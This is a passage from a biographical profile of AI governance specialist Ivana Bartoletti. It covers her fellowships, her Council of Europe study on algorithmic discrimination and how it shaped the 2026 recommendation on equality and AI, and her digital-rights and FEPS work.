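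She may have changed her mind for good reasons. Rapid change makes licensing difficult, and India and Britain may need different rules. But soft rules in India also suit Wipro, an Indian company that sells AI. Stricter laws would benefit it too, by bringing more customers for its advice on governing AI. Her public statements don't show how much her employer's position has influenced her own. She still supports regulation, as the Riyadh interview shows.

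Bartoletti told AI Magazine that writing, advising governments and speaking at conferences all matter, but that anyone who wants to change how organisations build AI has to work inside one, because "that is where the real decisions are made." She added that her corporate and policy work inform each other.

The AI policy supports her view to some extent. Her office approves rules that apply across a company of more than 230,000 people and require biased systems to be held back, which no campaign group can order. However, Wipro can change the policy whenever it likes, and an applicant rejected by a client's software cannot enforce it. Those limits are the reasons for wanting a regulator. Her job also includes presenting Wipro's views to policymakers, so an official who hears from her needs to know whether she is speaking for the company or for the campaign.

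### Recognition in 2022 and 2026

In 2022 Bartoletti won a Privacy Leader of the Year award at the PICCASO Privacy Awards, according to Virginia Tech. PICCASO is a British network for people who work in privacy and data protection. AI governance was not yet part of her title when she won.

AI Magazine's *Top 100 Women* (2026) ranked her 27th, one place above Allie K. Miller, a former head of machine learning for start-ups at Amazon's cloud business. The magazine's publisher, BizClik, also runs technology conferences. Her entry praises her for balancing innovation with human rights but does not explain how the editors decided the ranking.

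## University fellowships, the Council of Europe and digital rights, from 2021

Since 2021 Bartoletti has held two university fellowships alongside her main job, though there is little public record of either. Her work for the Council of Europe is far better documented. The Council is a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In March 2026 it adopted a recommendation on equality and AI that draws on a study she co-wrote.

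### Two visiting fellowships

A visiting fellow is a guest of a university, usually someone with a job elsewhere, who joins in its seminars and research for a fixed period. Neither of Bartoletti's fellowships was a professorship, which is a senior academic post normally awarded for published research.

Bartoletti's first fellowship was at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. According to the institute's profile, she was a visiting policy fellow from January 2021 to January 2023 and worked on how to share information around the world without giving up privacy, security or human rights.

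In September 2021 she hosted a conversation there with Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner. The announcement, the Oxford Internet Institute's *A new Bretton Woods for Data* (2021), describes the paradox that countries' data protection laws were converging on a high standard while more and more countries were restricting transfers of personal data abroad in the name of sovereignty, security or business growth.

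Similar privacy laws don't settle the dispute over data transfers because they mostly govern companies, and much of the dispute is about government access to data. Many firms relied on an agreement called Privacy Shield to store Europeans' data, such as staff records, with American cloud providers, until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020. The court objected that American intelligence agencies could obtain the data and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge this. A firm's contract with its cloud provider does not bind those agencies, whatever its terms.

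At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, the Allied countries agreed rules for exchange rates and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. An equivalent for data would need governments to accept common limits on their own access to data. The wealthy countries of the OECD took a step in that direction in December 2022 with a declaration on how their security and police agencies may obtain data from companies. The declaration is not binding, and China and India are outside the OECD. The comparison also makes the idea look a little stronger than it is, because the Bretton Woods institutions could lend money to countries that joined, while a data treaty would offer no such reward.

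The announcement lists Bartoletti as technical director for privacy at Deloitte, so she probably moved to Wipro in the last four months of 2021.

In January 2023 Virginia Tech named her the first visiting cybersecurity and privacy executive fellow at its Pamplin College of Business. She was to work with academics and doctoral students, take part in seminars and contribute to cybersecurity research. The two-year appointment would have ended in early 2025, and there is no known announcement of a renewal. Later biographies still list the fellowship, but this is weak evidence that it was renewed, because biographies often include outdated titles. In October 2025 a Council of Europe attendance list still described her as a visiting fellow at Oxford, nearly three years after she had left.

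Neither fellowship is known to have produced an academic paper. Her Oxford profile lists only her two books from 2020, which she published before she arrived.

### How the Council of Europe study explains discrimination

Bartoletti wrote *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* with Raphaële Xenidis, an assistant professor of European law at Sciences Po in Paris. Two Council of Europe committees, one on gender equality and one on discrimination, commissioned it. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) argue that biased data is only part of the problem. They consulted many of their online sources between June and October 2022, while Bartoletti was still at Oxford, where her research was on a rather different subject.

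They follow a classification by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag, in which bias can enter at every stage of a system's life. Data may accurately record an unequal society, in which women have earned less than men. It may also leave out part of the population, as when a company advertises only in mostly white neighbourhoods and then treats its customers as typical. Developers may choose a measure that stands in for something else, such as a postcode that largely reveals race. They may also test the product on an unrepresentative group. In two widely used sets of test photographs for facial analysis, about 80 and 86 per cent of the subjects had lighter skin, so a product could score well and still fail often on people with darker skin.

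Bias can also enter when people use the software's output. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants treated white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with similar computer-generated risk scores. Having a person check a system's output may therefore not make it safe, because that person may accept the score out of trust in the machine or add a prejudice that the score did not reflect.

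Bartoletti and Xenidis give three main reasons why algorithmic discrimination differs from the ordinary kind:

- **Scale.** A prejudiced bank employee may overcharge some of the applicants he meets, but software can do the same to every applicant with an African-sounding name.
- **Accountability.** People can usually appeal against a human decision, but they may not know that software made one, and the supplier may refuse to open it to scrutiny.
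- **Origin.** The fault may lie in the data, the design or the way staff use the result, so it is hard to find and hard to pin on anyone.

One of their examples, a 2020 experiment by the research group AlgorithmWatch, involves all three. The group placed a job advert for a truck driver on Facebook without targeting any particular audience. Facebook showed it to 4,864 men and 386 women, and showed an advert for an educator to 6,456 women and 258 men. Facebook's software shows adverts to the people it predicts will respond, and it had probably learned from past behaviour that men and women click on different kinds of job.

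A woman with a lorry licence who was looking for work that week but never saw the advert would have had no reason to suspect that it existed and no rejection to appeal against. The employer had not asked Facebook to exclude her, and Facebook could reply that its software was only predicting clicks. Her not applying would also add to the data suggesting to the software that women aren't interested in driving lorries. Bartoletti and Xenidis conclude that employers must deliberately aim adverts for better-paid, typically male jobs at women, because leaving distribution to the software is likely to reproduce the old pattern.

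The comparison is somewhat generous to human decision-makers. A manager who throws out women's applications leaves no record of his motives, and nobody can rerun his decisions with the names changed. AlgorithmWatch could test Facebook by placing adverts and counting who saw them. Software is therefore sometimes easier to check than a person, if outsiders have access to it. That access depends largely on the law and on what companies choose to keep secret, so rights of access are the most important part of the remedy.

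### Gaps in the law

Existing law can work well when the discrimination is obvious. In a Finnish case from the study, an online lender refused a man a loan. The country's equality ombudsman found that the lender's statistical model penalised him for being male, speaking Finnish and living in the countryside. The lender had not looked at the man's own credit history. A tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination on several grounds.

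He had a refusal to complain about, an official who could find out how the model worked, and a model that used sex and language openly. Without these, such a case is much harder to make. Amazon's experimental tool for screening CVs gave women lower scores because it was trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. Neutralising words like "women" didn't fix the problem, because the system could infer sex from other details. Lawyers call this discrimination by proxy.

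People can also face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. A company refused credit to a German customer, who learned that the likely reason was that she was a woman of around 40. The model apparently associated that group with divorce and lower income. A court that compared all women with all men might miss the harm. Bartoletti and Xenidis want European governments to make clear that the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights covers discrimination by proxy and discrimination based on a combination of characteristics.

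A larger gap in that ban, Article 14, is that it applies only together with another right in the Convention, which contains no general right to a job or a loan. A later protocol prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of any legal right, but only 20 of the 46 states had ratified it when the study came out.

Proving discrimination is another obstacle. The burden of proof can shift to the defendant once the claimant has shown enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, but the truck driver cannot do that without Facebook's figures. In slides about the study, Bartoletti and Xenidis propose adjusting the presumptions and the burden of proof to reflect how common bias is and how much more the company knows than the claimant.

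Data protection law, Bartoletti's own field, can also make discrimination harder to detect. Testing whether a lending model treats ethnic minorities worse requires knowing which applicants belong to them, and the GDPR restricts the use of that information. Legal scholars disagreed on whether it allowed companies to process such data to look for bias, and many European countries collect little equality data. Bartoletti and Xenidis were wary of giving big technology companies another reason to gather sensitive information. They suggested giving access to others instead, possibly equality bodies, labour inspectorates and campaign groups with a legitimate interest. The EU took a different route in its AI Act the following year, letting developers of high-risk systems use such data themselves to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

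### What the authors proposed

Their central legal idea is the "positive obligation", under which a state can breach someone's Convention rights by failing to protect them, even if no official did anything wrong. Bartoletti and Xenidis would build on this to require suppliers and users of AI systems to take reasonable steps against discrimination in advance. A victim could then point to the steps a company had not taken, which is much easier than explaining what happened inside its model.

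They also recommended compulsory assessments of discrimination risk throughout a system's life, public supervision and a way for victims to sue as a group. They said states should consider requiring organisations that use AI to publish statistics that would help people judge whether a system discriminates. The Women Leading in AI recommendations of 2019 had also included assessments and certificates, and one of their odder features was a promise of reduced liability with a certificate. The summary of the new recommendations contains no such promise.

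The study is sceptical of technical fixes for bias. When OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 kept depicting chief executives as men, the company appeared to add words such as "female" or "black" to some users' requests. The study accepts that this may weaken stereotypes over time but notes that it does not address their causes. It also argues that suppliers should not have wide discretion over how they prevent discrimination. That position is in tension with Wipro's AI policy, under which the company decides which bias is serious enough to fix.

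The pages on diversity in the AI workforce are less convincing. They describe how five male developers at Google made a drawing game that did not recognise high heels as shoes. But the game learned from both its early users and its developers, so a mixed team might have released a game with the same fault. The pages also cite figures linking diverse companies with higher profits, but these figures do not show that diversity caused the profits.

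It is not clear which parts of the study Bartoletti wrote and which Xenidis wrote. Much of the framework resembles Xenidis's earlier work, including a 2021 report with the legal scholar Janneke Gerards that is the source of the study's list of six challenges. Bartoletti presented the findings at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence systems to promote equality* (2023).

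### From the study to the 2026 recommendation

The Council's governments had told the two committees to produce a study and then, depending on its results, possibly a legal instrument. Bartoletti and Xenidis recommended that an expert committee draft one, and the Council set up the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence, Equality and Discrimination.

Bartoletti served on the committee as one of six independent experts. The others included Xenidis and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch law professor who had written an earlier study of AI and discrimination for the Council of Europe. The Council's *Report of the 1st meeting* lists all six as attending in Strasbourg in February 2024, when the committee agreed to review the key terms defined in the 2023 study.

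She was also on the attendance list for the second meeting, in September 2024, where the committee went through a complete first draft. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 2nd meeting* shows that the Council's secretariat had written the draft, so the experts were mainly commenting on it.

Bartoletti missed the other two meetings. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 3rd meeting* records her apologies for February 2025, when the committee settled the version for public consultation. She was absent again in October 2025, when it agreed the final text over three days. According to the *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025), the committee added a paragraph at that meeting on public registers of AI systems and, at Germany's request, another that frees states from applying the recommendation where their national security is directly concerned. She may have sent written comments, but the reports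 do not attribute any to her. She therefore probably influenced the result more through the study than through the negotiations.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* on 4 March 2026. The recommendation does not name the 2023 study, but it fairly clearly draws on it. The study criticised algorithmic systems "built and sustained by historic data and models" that repeat stereotypes. The recommendation's preamble warns of AI systems "built upon and sustained by data and models" that do the same, and both texts mention "false assumptions" about people. The recommendation also takes up several measures the study proposed, including positive action, impact assessments, collective claims and a role for civil society in setting technical standards. Other people, some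 of them on the same committee, had been making similar proposals, so an overlap in one measure would prove little. But the matching phrases and the committee's review of the study's definitions make a coincidence very unlikely.

The provisions most useful to the woman with the lorry licence don't depend on her noticing anything. States should consider giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems. Where national law permits, they should also let those bodies go to court in the public interest without a named victim. The burden of proof could shift to a company accused of doing nothing to prevent bias.

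The Council of Europe text weakened some of the paper's proposals. The paper had raised the possibility of a legal duty to publish statistics. The text instead calls for data to go to the authorities and, "where appropriate", to the people affected, which leaves out journalists and researchers like those at AlgorithmWatch. The paper had also suggested requiring AI companies to have an equality strategy, but the text only asks governments to encourage and support employers to diversify their staff. Its liability provision is more severe. States may consider making suppliers and users of AI (Wipro is both) strictly liable for discrimination, meaning liable even if they were not careless.

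The recommendation is not legally binding, so a person who suffers discrimination cannot rely on it alone in court, and its effect depends on what national parliaments do with it. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, governments are supposed to review their progress regularly and report it to the Committee of Ministers, and the Council's anti-discrimination committee plans to help by compiling good practices or tools.

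### AUDRi and digital rights

The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) works on a similar problem at the United Nations. Equality Now and Women Leading in AI launched it in 2022 to campaign for a global framework of digital rights, based on human rights law, that addresses discrimination against women. National laws deal poorly with many online harms. If a man in one country uses a website in a second to publish a fake sexual video of a woman in a third, her protection may depend on which police force is willing to act.

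Bartoletti was involved through her network, which was one of the two partners in the launch. Later that year she gave a talk with Equality Now's Emma Gibson at the Internet Governance Forum, the clearest sign of her own involvement. It is unclear whether she has held any post in the alliance.

### Writing for the European centre-left

Her connection with the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a Brussels foundation close to Europe's social democratic parties, began before her career in AI. FEPS's page on her lists a March 2015 contribution to *Woman Up! 2*, a book of transatlantic dialogue. She was active in the Fabian Women's Network at the time.

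In May 2020, early in the pandemic, she warned in an article for its magazine against the "trap" of setting privacy against health. She asked how governments could gain the public health benefits without surveillance. Governments could choose between designs for contact-tracing apps that spring. Some apps sent records of people's encounters to a central database, while others kept them on the phone and warned its owner directly.

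FEPS published Bartoletti's *A Digital Union Based on European Values* on 12 June 2024, three days after the European Parliament elections ended, and launched it in Brussels that October. The book is part of a series of primers and appears to be her first as sole author since *An Artificial Revolution*.

That December she took part in a FEPS event in Stockholm on "algorithmic management", in which software assigns shifts, sets targets or rates employees, and on co-determination, workers' right to a say in how their employer runs the business. Swedish employers generally have to negotiate with unions before making major changes at work, so a union can ask how a scheduling system ranks people before the employer installs it. A regulator or court would often act only after the system had caused harm. *Algorithmic rule*, on AI and the future of democracy in Sweden and beyond, followed in November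 2025. FEPS lists it among Bartoletti's publications but doesn't specify whether she wrote all or only part of it.
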